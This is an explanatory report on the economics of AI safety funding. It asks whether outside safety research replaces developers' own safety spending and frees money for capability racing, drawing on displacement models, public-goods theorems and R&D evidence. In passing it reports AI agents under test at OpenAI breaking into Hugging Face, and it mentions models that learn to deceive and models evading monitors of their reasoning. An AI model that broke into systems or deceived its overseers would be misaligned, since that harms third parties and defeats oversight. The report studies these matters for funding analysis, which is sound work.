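# Externalities of AI safety work: when research replaces company safety spending and when it adds to it

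## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents or misuse. Some of it is done by the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which this report calls developers. Nonprofits, universities, governments and independent researchers do the rest, and developers can often use their results without paying for them.

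The claim is that useful safety research can still free up money for a developer to spend on racing, which means trying to build stronger systems before competitors do. Suppose a developer plans to spend $2 million on a tool that stops its coding agent from deleting files it shouldn't touch. (The figures here and below are invented.) A nonprofit publishes an equally good tool first, so the developer cancels its own project. The developer's customers end up about as safe as they would have been anyway, and the developer has $2 million to spend on something else, quite possibly more computing power for its next model. The nonprofit solved a real problem well, but it may still have sped up the race a little.

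*Notes on risk compensation* first models what most people would assume, that outside safety work simply adds to whatever the developer does. In this game, a lab chooses a baseline amount of safety work and a level of capabilities, and then people outside the lab add safety work of their own. More outside work always raises the odds of survival in this game, whatever the lab's policy, because the lab moves first and cannot respond. Real developers can anticipate outside work, and they set new budgets every year, so they can adjust to it.

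### Terms

Five terms from economics and the study of charity do most of the work in what follows.

| Term | Meaning | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | An effect of an action, good (positive) or bad (negative), on people who took no part in deciding on it | A developer releases a model that helps criminals write malware, and hospitals pay for the clean-up |
| Counterfactual impact | The difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise | A researcher fixes a flaw that the developer would have fixed a month later, so the impact is one month of protection |
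| Substitute | Outside work that leads a developer to spend less on safety than it otherwise would | A free filter for questions about nerve agents lets a developer drop plans to build one |
| Complement | Outside work that leads a developer to spend more on safety than it otherwise would | An outside test catches a model lying about its work, and the developer hires a team to find out why |
| Public good | Something that one party can use without leaving less for the others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using | A university group publishes a way to detect hidden instructions in a model's input, and every developer can adopt it |

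"Outside safety work" means research that the developers who use it did not pay for. "Substitute" and "complement" describe how a developer responds to such work, so the same research can be either. If a developer was about to build its own nerve-agent filter and cancels that work because it can use the free one, the free filter is a substitute. The same filter is a complement when a developer that had never planned to have one hires two engineers to install and maintain it.

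In this subject, "public good" can refer to two things. A published safety technique is a public good among developers, and safety itself, in the sense of no disaster happening, is a public good for everybody. *Safety and performance with competing managers* models the second case. Each manager might cause a bad outcome for all the managers, including itself, and all of them benefit equally when any of them buys safety. The buyer therefore bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. This gives each manager a reason to free-ride, or rely on the safety others pay for, so they all buy too little, even if only their own combined payoffs count.

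That result is the usual argument for outside funding. If developers spend too little on safety, a charity or a government can make up the shortfall. But a developer that free-rides on its competitors' safety spending can also free-ride on the charity's, and the argument below depends on whether it does.

### The argument, premise by premise

This form of the argument dates from September 2026, two months after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It has four premises.

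1. Developers have commercial reasons to pay for safety: it protects their brand, and it prevents harm that would bring lawsuits or regulation. They fund safety until a further dollar earns as much there as it would in capabilities.
2. A developer would therefore have got commercially useful safety work done anyway, so a person who does it adds roughly nothing to safety.
3. If that person does the work for less than the developer would otherwise have paid, the developer has money left over.
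4. The developer uses most of that money to race.

If all four hold, commercially useful safety work done for free or at a discount has about zero effect on safety itself, and a small negative externality through the race.

The first premise is standard economics about spending at the margin, meaning the next dollar rather than the average one. A developer with no safeguards gains a great deal from its first few, since without them it would face a scandal within days. It gains much less from its hundredth round of testing. At some point another dollar of testing is worth no more to the company than another dollar of capability spending (money, compute and staff for making systems more powerful), and a profit-seeking company stops increasing its spending on testing.

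Developers have moved towards behaving like this. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI between 2018 and 2023, recalls being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side, with room still left for research that had no commercial application. He thinks staying insulated is probably harder now. Transformer reports that from around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish as they began to sell products. This is evidence that commercial value counts for more than it used to, but it does not show that anyone at these companies compares the returns on the last safety dollar and the last capabilities dollar, so the premise is best read as a simplification. Some developers plausibly also spend money on preventing human extinction for its own sake. Such a company might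 respond to free outside work by moving its safety staff on to the next problem, in which case the later premises would not hold for it.

The first premise does not fully support the second. If a developer will pay for a certain amount of safety work, somebody will do it, but not necessarily equally well. Someone who worries about catastrophe may look for the cause of a model's bad behaviour, while someone working towards an easily measured target may train away the visible symptom and leave a model that has learned to deceive. "Roughly nothing" is therefore an estimate for a researcher who does about what the replacement would have done. It is no reason to think that safety staff at developers are useless, and a company that fills its safety posts with people who care little about the worst outcomes could hide serious problems without fixing them.

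Comparing what the developer's own staff do now that they have a paper with what they would have done without it is a better way to judge the paper's effect than asking whether it would exist without a particular researcher. Researchers who ask that about their own work usually get a flattering answer. The argument also compares a safety-minded researcher with a replacement from outside the community of people who take jobs for altruistic reasons, because another altruist would have to leave other useful work to take the post. That choice of comparison is debatable.

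The third premise is about price. Suppose a gifted researcher takes a safety job at a developer for $500,000 a year because she believes in the work, and the developer would have had to pay $800,000 for someone equally good without that motive. The $800,000 is the replacement cost, so she saves the company $300,000 a year. If she had asked for $800,000, she would have saved it nothing. A company can save money this way without anyone being cynical, and without the researcher or the company noticing.

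The fourth premise is partly a consequence of the first and partly a guess. If the developer had balanced its spending so that the last dollar earned the same on safety and on capabilities, and it then receives a piece of safety work for free, the most valuable uses of safety money are already covered. The next dollar spent on safety earns less than it did before, so the developer moves money to capabilities. But a company can also spend money on other things, so it doesn't follow that most of the money would go to capabilities.

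### Who pays, who uses it, who is responsible

Money that a developer spends on a safety researcher's salary cannot go on chips. The researcher on $500,000 spares her employer an $800,000 hire but also costs it $500,000, so the net saving is $300,000. If she did the same work at a nonprofit and gave it away, the developer would still avoid the $800,000 hire but pay her nothing, so it would save the full $800,000. On this narrow measure, the independent researcher does more for the race than the employee, the reverse of what most people would expect. This holds only for work the developer would otherwise have bought.

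An employee's unpublished work can save money for one company, but publishing it as a tool can save money for every developer that adopts it. Each developer saves only what it would otherwise have spent. A developer that would have gone without the tool saves nothing but becomes safer, and a full account has to include both that gain and the other developers' savings.

It is also unclear from the argument who is responsible for this saving. A researcher at a nonprofit does the work and a foundation funds it, and the tool would not exist without both. If each is blamed for the whole saving, it is counted twice.

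### How large, and for which work

There are good reasons to think the effect is small, and the argument does not require it to be large. Outside work can save a developer no more than the developer would have spent on the same work, and developers' safety budgets are small. Until recently there was little commercial reward for work relevant to human extinction, and ignoring the effect has probably misled few funders so far. But the Hugging Face attack gave developers much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. If their safety budgets grow, outside work could save them more.

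Whether the externality is positive or negative can depend on how much one trusts the developer. Someone who believes that a particular developer, such as Anthropic, mostly cares about the good of humanity and is sensible enough to act on it should count money saved for that developer as a positive externality. Two people can therefore agree on everything else, including the amount saved, and still disagree about whether the saving did harm.

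The argument's most important limit is that it applies mainly to safety research a developer would buy for business reasons. It applies much less to research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) that does little for a company's sales or legal position, such as theoretical work on how to control systems far more capable than any that now exist. No developer would have paid much for that work on commercial grounds, so it replaces little company spending. As a rough test, a funder can ask whether a developer could plausibly produce the same result within a couple of months. If so, funding the work adds much less than it seems to.

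The observation that safety work has commercial value predates this argument. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) pointed out that alignment, the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend, matters both commercially and for safety. They advised governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accident or misuse risks, and described four problems that could undercut such efforts.

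The advice from Guest and colleagues and the September 2026 argument support overlapping but different sets of projects. A monitor that stops an agent from wiping a customer's database reduces accidents, so it passes their test. But a developer would also pay well for it, so research on it would probably replace company spending. Commercial value can also change quickly. Before the summer of 2026, a developer might have seen little business value in research on containing large groups of agents, but that view would be odd after the Hugging Face attack.

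### How this differs from capability side effects

A better-known worry in the field is that safety techniques themselves make models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the model easier to steer and also a much better product.

That worry concerns what the research contains, while the budget externality concerns who paid for it. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't help anyone build a stronger model, but it can save a developer the money it would have spent building its own filter. A training method that makes models both safer and more capable can advance capabilities at a developer without saving it any money, if the developer would never have paid to invent the method. Some projects have both effects, and anyone assessing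 them has to count each separately. The capability effect may well be the larger of the two.

They also differ in how much depends on the developer's choices. A technique that improves models does so as soon as someone uses it. The budget effect needs a further decision, because the developer must cut its own safety spending and then put the savings into racing, and it could do neither. (A separate argument, that safer systems produce fewer of the public warning signs that move governments to act, depends on decisions by still more people.)

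A remedy for one problem may therefore not address the other. A research group that worries about improving capabilities can choose its topics carefully or keep some results private. If it worries about replacing company safety spending, it can charge developers what the work would have cost them. But if a group sold its training method at that price, the developers would save nothing, and their models would improve as much as if the method were free.

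## How outside safety work displaces company spending

When outsiders do useful safety work for free, a developer might cancel one of its own projects, trim one, or change nothing. A small model with one developer and one budget gives the size of this cut, called the displacement rate, and shows what it depends on.

### One developer, one budget

A developer with a budget W spends s on safety and the rest, W − s, on capabilities. Outsiders also give it usable safety work that would have cost it e to produce itself. It therefore ends up with safety work worth s + e.

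Let B(s + e) be what the developer gains from that much safety work, and C(W − s) what it gains from its capability spending. B measures the gain to the company, which may include some concern for the public but will usually be smaller than the gain to everyone. The developer chooses s to make this sum as large as possible:

B(s + e) + C(W − s)

B′ and C′ are the gains from one more dollar of each kind of spending. At the best choice of s, B′ = C′, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving a dollar from one kind to the other. B″ and C″ are the rates at which those gains change as spending rises. Both are negative because each extra dollar does less good than the one before.

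Now outsiders supply one more dollar's worth of safety work. If the developer changed nothing, its next safety dollar would earn less than its next capabilities dollar, so it moves some money across. Call the amount it moves d. Its total safety work then rises by 1 − d, which changes B′ by B″ × (1 − d). Its capability spending rises by d, which changes C′ by C″ × d. The two sides balance again when these changes are equal, and solving for d gives the displacement rate:

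d = B″ / (B″ + C″)

Since B″ and C″ are both negative, d lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the returns to safety fall off much faster than the returns to capabilities, and close to 0 in the opposite case.

This example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Let W = 100, B = ln(s + e) and C = 19 × ln(W − s). The natural logarithm, ln, is a standard way to model diminishing returns, so that every doubling of spending adds the same amount. Without outside work, the developer spends 5 on safety and 95 on capabilities. The next dollar then adds the same value in either area, since 1/5 and 19/95 both equal 0.20.

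Then a nonprofit gives away safety work worth 1. If the developer still spent 5 on safety, its next safety dollar would earn only 1/6, or about 0.17. So it cuts its safety spending to 4.05, where the next dollar earns about 0.198 whether it goes to safety or capabilities. It moves the 0.95 it saves to capabilities. Its total safety work therefore rises only from 5 to 5.05, a displacement rate of 0.95.

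The gift has the same effect as cash, whatever the shapes of B and C, as long as the developer still has safety spending it can cut. If the nonprofit had given $1 million with no conditions, the developer would have had $101 million to spend and would have put 5% of it, or $5.05 million, into safety. The displacement rate is therefore 1 minus the share of an extra dollar of budget that the developer would spend on safety. That share is easier to think about than B″, and someone inside a company could plausibly estimate it.

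The displacement rate, d, is closer to 1 when a company spends a smaller share of its budget on safety. In the logarithmic case, the company divides an extra dollar in the same proportions as its whole budget. A company that spends 20% on safety therefore cuts its own safety spending by 80 cents for each outside dollar it receives (d = 0.80). One that spends 1% cuts 99 cents per dollar (d = 0.99), though it has little safety spending to cut.

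This last result depends more on the assumption of logarithmic returns than the formula does. Under that assumption, a 1% increase in spending on either safety or capabilities lowers the value of the next dollar spent there by 1%. If the value fell faster than that for capabilities, the developer would keep more of the gift in safety. But for d to fall to one half at a 5% safety share, the same percentage increase in spending would have to lower the value of the next dollar by 19 times as large a percentage for capabilities as for safety. A company with a small safety budget may also be about to expand it, in which case it would not divide its next dollar in the same proportions as its existing budget.

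### When displacement is weaker or absent

Displacement stops when the developer has nothing left to cut. In the example, this happens once outside work reaches about 5.3, and any outside work beyond that adds to safety in full. If outsiders supplied 10, the developer would cut its own spending from 5 to zero, and total safety work would double from 5 to 10. A very large outside programme can therefore do more good per dollar than a small one.

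For some kinds of safety work, such as theoretical research on controlling systems far beyond today's, even the company's first dollar may earn less than it would in capabilities. The company then spends nothing on that research even without outside work, so outside work displaces nothing. The logarithm cannot represent this case because it makes the first dollar of safety spending enormously valuable, so the figure of 0.95 shouldn't be applied to such research.

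A legal minimum can prevent displacement or make it complete, depending on whether it applies to the developer's spending or to the level of safety. Suppose the law requires the developer to spend at least 6 on safety. The developer would rather spend less, so it spends exactly 6 with or without outside help, and all the outside work adds to safety. Now suppose the law instead requires a level of safety that costs 6 to reach, no matter who pays. The developer counts the free outside work, worth 1, towards the target and spends 5. The outside work then adds nothing to safety, whereas it would add something without the law, though total safety is still higher with the law.

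Neither kind of law was common at the start of 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law.

Outside work can also be a poor substitute for what the company would have built. A university's filter may work on the university's own test questions but miss most of what real customers type. If only 40% of the work is usable, the developer cuts its spending by 0.38 instead of 0.95. The smaller cut looks better for the nonprofit, but total safety rises by only 0.02. Making research harder to use saves developers less, but it also removes most of the research's already small benefit.

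| What happens when outsiders supply work that cost them 1 | Developer's safety spending before | After | Rise in total safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5 | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| The developer would never pay for this kind of work | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A law requires spending of at least 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| A law requires a result that costs 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Only 40% of the outside work is usable | 5 | 4.62 | 0.02 |

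In all these cases, outside work is a finished product. Some outside work is more like a tool, such as a faster way to search a model for dangerous behaviour, that makes each of the developer's own safety dollars go further. If a tool makes them go 20% further, the developer in the basic example still spends 5 but gets safety work worth 6. The developer has less reason to spend because it already gets more safety, but more reason to spend because additional safety is cheaper, and with logarithms the two effects cancel. With other shapes of B, it might spend somewhat more or less.

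### The neutrality theorems

Economists worked out a similar problem in the 1980s for people who give money to a public good. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) showed that moving money between givers doesn't change the total they give, even if some are much more willing to give than others.

Suppose, for example, that two neighbours each have $60 and pay into a fund for street lighting, and each wants to spend as much on themselves as the fund holds in total. Each gives $20, so the fund holds $40 and each has $40 left. Then someone takes $10 from one neighbour and gives it to the other. The poorer one cuts her gift to $10 and the richer one raises his to $30. The fund still holds $40, and each neighbour still has $40 left.

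In Warr's proof, each giver divides their money so that the last dollar is worth as much to them in private spending as in the public good. Once prices and the total amount of the public good are known, this determines each giver's private spending, whatever their income. Adding up all the givers' budgets then gives one equation for the total, in which the only income is the group's combined income.

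Governments have the same problem. If the state taxes each neighbour $5 and puts the $10 into the fund, each neighbour gives $5 less and the total is still $40. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this complete crowding out among the surprises in a 1986 paper by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (BBV) that extended Warr's result.

For AI safety, it matters who pays. Each dollar of the tax displaced a dollar of gifts because the givers themselves paid it. If a stranger had put $10 into the fund, the neighbours would have cut their gifts by about $6.70 in total and the fund would have grown by about $3.30, because the group as a whole would have been richer. Foundations that pay for AI safety research resemble the stranger, since they mostly spend money that didn't come from developers' budgets. The theorems therefore imply a displacement rate of exactly 1 for a levy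 on developers that pays for research they were already buying, but not for outside safety work.

The conditions are strict even for the levy. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) show in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* that small transfers among givers leave the total given unchanged, but larger ones can change who gives and therefore the total. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this work, that a transfer leaves the total unchanged only if everyone it affects was already giving and nobody loses so much that they stop.

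In the basic model, transferring money from someone who gives nothing to someone who gives would normally raise total giving. So if an AI company spends nothing on some kind of safety research, a levy on the company to fund that research could increase total spending on it.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, a later paper, shows that neutrality fails when givers take account of how their own gifts change the relative prices of private goods. This could easily apply to the handful of AI developers that together employ many of the world's best-paid researchers and buy a large share of its advanced chips. The basic neutrality result still has some laboratory support. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, moving income around within groups didn't change how much they gave in total, although individuals adjusted less than the theory predicts.

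### Warm glow, and what a company gets from doing its own work

The economist James Andreoni thought the theory described real givers badly. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), he showed that if people care only about the total given, the share who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. But charities in large countries have millions of donors.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that people also enjoy giving. They may want the "warm glow" of having helped, or want to avoid guilt or the disapproval of others. In the neutrality theorems, a giver's wellbeing is U(x, G), where x is private spending and G is the total amount of the public good. With warm glow, it also depends on the giver's own gift g and becomes U(x, G, g). Someone else's dollar is then no longer a perfect replacement for the giver's own. Andreoni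 concluded that crowding out would be incomplete, and that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones would raise G.

A developer can get benefits from its own safety work that it can't get from a free copy of someone else's. It can tell customers and regulators that the work is its own. It also keeps a team that understands its models and can fix the next problem faster. And it can hire researchers who will only join a company that does serious safety research.

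Adding this to the model makes a large difference. Suppose half of the developer's gain from safety comes from the total amount and half from the part it does itself, so the safety term becomes ½ ln(s + e) + ½ ln(s). The developer still spends 5 when there is no outside work, but when there is outside work worth 1, it now cuts its spending only to about 4.57. Total safety rises by 0.57, over ten times as much as before. The even split is arbitrary, but the example shows that the 0.95 in the basic model depends heavily on the developer not caring who does the work. This is probably the model's most doubtful assumption, at least for developers that sell themselves as careful.

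### Do developers really balance their spending?

The model also assumes that a developer compares its last safety dollar with its last capabilities dollar. In practice, companies budget by project and team, so a free tool that does 60% of a planned project may save a company nothing if it still has to hire the same four engineers for the rest. A tool that does the whole project might save all four salaries. The model's smooth formula can still be about right on average over many projects, but it predicts the savings on any single project poorly.

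The company may not even be choosing safety measures for their effect on safety. A developer's "safety budget" is how much usefulness it will give up to make its AI safer. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an August 2026 post from the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, says this concept makes sense when the developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. The post describes two kinds of situation where this happens.

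In one, the developer has the same values and beliefs as the people worried about risk, but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. Redwood Research calls this the "rushed reasonable developer". The displacement model fits this developer well, but the freed money is not a loss by the worried person's own standards, because the developer moves money to capabilities only when that is the better use. Redwood Research also points out that, if returns to capability diminish, anything that makes such a developer more powerful leads it to spend more on safety. In the example above, this effect is the 5 cents of each extra dollar that go to safety. The real effect is weaker than the example suggests, because capability advances leak to other companies.

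In the other situation, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks, but some people can pressure it, most simply by working there and being able to threaten to quit. In the basic version, the company accepts safety measures up to a fixed total cost, and the people pressuring it choose the ones that reduce risk most for their cost.

Bargaining between staff and managers can lead to an efficient choice of safety measures, but it gives a very different displacement rate from the basic model. Suppose staff have won safety measures that cost the company 5, and a nonprofit then provides one of them, costing 1, for free. The staff can ask for another measure in its place, so the company still spends 5 and nothing is displaced. The rate rises only if managers treat the free tool as a reason to renegotiate, which they may well do. High displacement therefore requires that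 the company be free to move the saving out of safety, as well as choose efficiently between safety measures.

Redwood Research thinks it plausible that a third situation matters more than these, in which the company acts under pressure from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public, or employees who haven't thought much about the risks. The company then looks for the lowest-cost way to satisfy them. Outside risk assessors push it towards measures they can justify to their own audience, and laws push it towards measures chosen in advance that an inspector can verify. A rule that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would lead to efficient choices, but Redwood Research considers such a rule very unlikely. It expects companies to run risks of 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a cap.

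When a company spends on safety because of outside pressure, displacement depends on what the people applying that pressure can see. If a newspaper has embarrassed a developer over its chatbot's advice to teenagers, a free and well-known test for bad advice may let the developer cancel its own test and save the whole cost. A better method for finding hidden goals in a model might save the developer nothing, because nobody was asking for one, and the developer might not adopt it. A funder who wants to avoid replacing company spending would then do better to ask what the company's critics are demanding than to estimate the company's returns on safety. Redwood Research advises judging a proposal partly by its cost to the company and partly by how easily outsiders can understand it and check that it has happened.

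### Companies that build on someone else's model

Most companies that use AI don't train frontier models. They pay for access to one and build a product on it, and both they and the model's provider can spend money on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one provider and several such firms competing. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

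The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, and each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the firms compete for customers. When the chatbot causes an accident, the firm, not the provider, loses reputation or is fined. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

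Each firm has a target level of safety, T, which is higher when accidents cost it more and lower when safety data is expensive. If the provider has collected n examples for safety training, these are worth n^ρ to a firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general examples fit a travel agency less well than its own. The firm then adds k:

k = max(0, T − n^ρ)

So the firm makes up only the shortfall. Suppose T is 100 and ρ is ½. If the provider collects 1,600 examples, they are worth 40 to each firm, and the firm adds 60. If the provider collects 2,500, they are worth 50, and the firm adds 50. Its customers are equally safe in both cases. More work by the provider makes the product safer only beyond 10,000 examples, when the firms have stopped spending altogether.

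Tsoy's firms buy safety data at a constant price and keep what they save as profit, rather than dividing up a fixed budget. Each extra dollar of profit is worth a dollar to them, however much profit they already have. This makes C″ zero in the formula for d, so d is 1 and displacement is complete, compared with 0.95 in the earlier example. Tsoy doesn't model charities, but a free public set of safety examples would have much the same effect as the provider's. Firms that were paying for their own examples would pay less, and their products would be no safer until the free set was large enough to replace their spending completely.

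The provider can invest too little in this market because it pays the whole cost of its safety work, while bargaining gives it only a share of what every firm gains. That share depends on its bargaining power. Suppose it gets half, through a flat subscription fee, and ρ is again ½. While the firms are still adding their own work, the provider then collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximize its and the firms' combined profit. If 6,400 examples would maximize that profit, it collects 1,600. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but they don't because each one bargains separately.

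Yet in this example the product is just as safe when the provider underinvests. Each firm would add 20 with 6,400 examples and adds 60 with 1,600, so safety comes to 100 either way. The market loses money, because every firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Underinvestment can reduce safety when the firms have stopped adding their own work, because only the provider's work is left.

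Competition between the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But tougher competition can also cut profits so much that firms invest less.

Here too, a regulator can regulate either spending or results. If it requires each firm to reach a level of safety above T, firms still cut their own spending by one unit for every unit of usable safety the provider supplies. If it instead makes the provider do more, firms do less, until they do nothing. Neither rule lowers total safety in Tsoy's model, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to give up on AI. He also suggests subsidising the provider, which could fix some of the underinvestment.

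Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. His results apply to the errors that a travel agency's customers would notice and complain about.

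## How much displacement occurs in practice

In the model, outside safety work can displace nearly all of a developer's own safety spending or none of it, depending on numbers that few people outside the company know. Economists have measured a similar effect when governments fund research. They call it crowding out if companies then spend less on their own research, and crowding in if they spend more.

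### Public money and company research

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies of research and development (R&D), most of them about government contracts with commercial firms. In 11 of the 33 sets of results, public money replaced private money on balance. Replacement was much more common in results for individual firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than in results for whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

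Studies of whole industries can easily find crowding in that isn't there. When a field starts to look promising, governments and companies may both put money into it without either reacting to the other. Public money can also push up pay. Goolsbee, cited by David and colleagues, found that increases in US public R&D raised the average wages of scientists and engineers. A company may then spend more without getting more research. The firm-level results, which split almost evenly, are therefore probably the better guide. The reviewers declined to give an overall answer because the programmes and industries differed so much.

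In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) got round the problem that governments choose what to fund by studying defence research, which rises and falls with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government more than with the prospects of any one civilian industry. Some industries, such as aerospace, always depend on defence money far more than others, such as textiles, so the economists could predict how much public money a nationwide change in defence research would bring each industry. They then examined what companies did with their own money.

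"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found crowding in both across 26 industries in 26 countries between 1987 and 2009 and among French firms between 1980 and 2015. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D. For the US aerospace industry in 2002, the paper estimates that $3.03 billion of defence research led to $1.95 billion of extra company research. That is 64 cents of new company money for each public dollar, or a displacement rate of −0.64.

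Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. A public contract may pay for a laboratory that the firm also uses for its own projects, or train a scientist who later works on them. What one firm learns with public money may help other firms in its industry. Public money may also let a firm that has trouble financing research do more of it. However, they counted only public money spent inside companies, which excludes research in universities, nonprofits and government laboratories, where most outside safety work happens.

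David and colleagues found just two studies of that kind of research. Toole compared US drug companies' research spending with publicly funded research in universities and institutes, across seven areas of medicine over fifteen years. When the accumulated public basic research in an area was 10% larger, companies spent about 5% more on research in that area six to eight years later. Adams surveyed 208 industrial laboratories and found that public academic research led companies to spend more on learning about academic research. A developer that hires engineers to adapt a free safety tool is similarly spending money to make use of outside work.

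### What carries over to AI developers

Moretti and colleagues counted all privately funded research in a firm or industry together, and Toole split it only by area of medicine. Neither approach would show a company moving money from safety to capabilities. In the earlier example, the developer moved $950,000 that way when outsiders gave it safety work worth $1 million. Its total research budget stayed at $100 million, so a study of total R&D would find no displacement, even though the developer's cut to safety spending offset 95% of the outside work. If the extra capability spending then helped the company grow, the same study could report crowding in.

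Public basic research may show that blocking a certain protein slows a disease, but a drug company earns nothing from this until it has developed and tested a drug. Some safety research is similar. If a university group finds that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, each developer still has to work out what to do about its own models. A finished filter leaves the developer much less to do. Toole's result also involves a lag of six to eight years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. The result is therefore some reason to expect low displacement for early discoveries, but hardly any for finished tools.

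The effect on wages probably carries over best to AI safety. Few people can do good AI safety research, and training more takes years. If a nonprofit hires five of these researchers, developers have five fewer to choose from, so they must pay more or do less safety research. This can happen even when the nonprofit's research has no commercial use, since a theorist studying far more capable systems might otherwise have taken a job testing chatbots. The nonprofit would then displace a developer's staff, but the developer would save money only if it left the job unfilled.

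A shortage of finance probably matters less, at least for the largest developers. Shared fixed costs could matter if a government paid a developer to build a secure facility for testing dangerous models, which the developer's own safety team could also use, but publishing a paper doesn't create such a facility.

### Which safety work developers would buy

Without direct measurements of displacement, the next best evidence is the safety research developers already do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and asked what a company would gain from each topic in reputation, dealing with regulation and product usefulness.

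The largest group, 39% of the papers, dealt with better ways to train models on human judgements. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and 13% were about keeping models reliable on unusual inputs. Only one paper studied "model organisms", models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test remedies on them. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about control, meaning methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to.

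Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and new kinds of AI that are safe by design. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the September 2026 post that makes the displacement argument, also singles out ambitious long-shot alignment research and research on how countries could check that others were keeping to an AI treaty. The table below combines these views, and its last column is a judgement rather than a measurement.

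| Safety work | What a developer gets from it | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on unusual inputs | Customers who can trust the model with important tasks | High |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests, and filters against misuse | Fewer scandals and fewer illegal outputs | High |
| Security against theft and break-ins | Protection for its own models and business | High |
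| Tests for dangerous abilities | Evidence for regulators, as long as the model passes | Mixed |
| Interpretability | Easier hiring, and perhaps better models later | Mixed |
| Model organisms | Little, and possibly lawsuits or new rules | Low |
| Theory, and methods for far more capable systems | Little for many years | Low |
| Ways to verify a treaty | Very little, since a treaty may restrict it | Close to none |

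Outside safety work can add something even when companies already do the same kind of work, as with tests for dangerous abilities. Regulators increasingly want these tests, so developers have good reason to produce them, but a developer also benefits if its tests are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and charities may do well to support testing no matter how much companies spend on it. A harder test from an independent group adds to the company's easier one rather than replacing it, and the company may have to explain a bad result.

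A company may prefer that research on model organisms not happen at all. A developer that shows how its own training can produce a deceptive model also creates evidence that it knew about the danger. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court might then be more likely to find it negligent if something goes wrong. Outside researchers don't have this problem, and their work on model organisms probably displaces very little.

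Other funders may pay for safety research that companies have little interest in. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, has put £59 million into AI with formal safety guarantees, part of the safe-by-design category. A foundation that funds the same research may replace government money. This kind of displacement has nothing to do with racing, but it still reduces what the foundation achieves.

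The paper counts are rough. Companies keep some of their work private, particularly on defences that attackers could study. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post that shared the study, Arthur Conmy said the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output in the period. The counts also don't measure cost, and an expensive security project may produce no papers.

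The counts are also dated. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind papers on testing models for stealth and on whether models can evade a monitor that reads their written reasoning. Both topics are close to control, which had no papers in the earlier data. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind has moved away from some of its interpretability work. If the company no longer plans to do a certain kind of interpretability research, outsiders who take it up will displace less of the company's own work. The counts also predate the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A funder should therefore ask developers what they plan to do next year, since their papers from two years ago may be misleading.

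There is little public information about how much money and how many people go into AI safety work. One informal estimate, from an online discussion among people in the field, puts more than half of AI safety talent inside the leading developers. Outside them, Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, had given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. Google DeepMind's reported spending in 2024 was £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing power behind its Gemini models, but this total isn't broken down to show safety spending. If the talent estimate is even roughly right, developers have safety teams they could cut or move to other work, so it is unusual for a company to have no safety work left to displace.

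### Theory and experiments

A more general argument is that theoretical safety research is less likely to be done anyway than experimental research on current models. Theory about how intelligent agents make decisions could apply to many kinds of AI, and anyone can use it once it is published, so a company that paid for it would get only a small part of the benefit, perhaps not for many years. At the other extreme, a company that stops its language model from making racist remarks gets most of the benefit, because few other companies have such models and the fix may not work well on theirs. That gives the company good reason to pay for the work itself.

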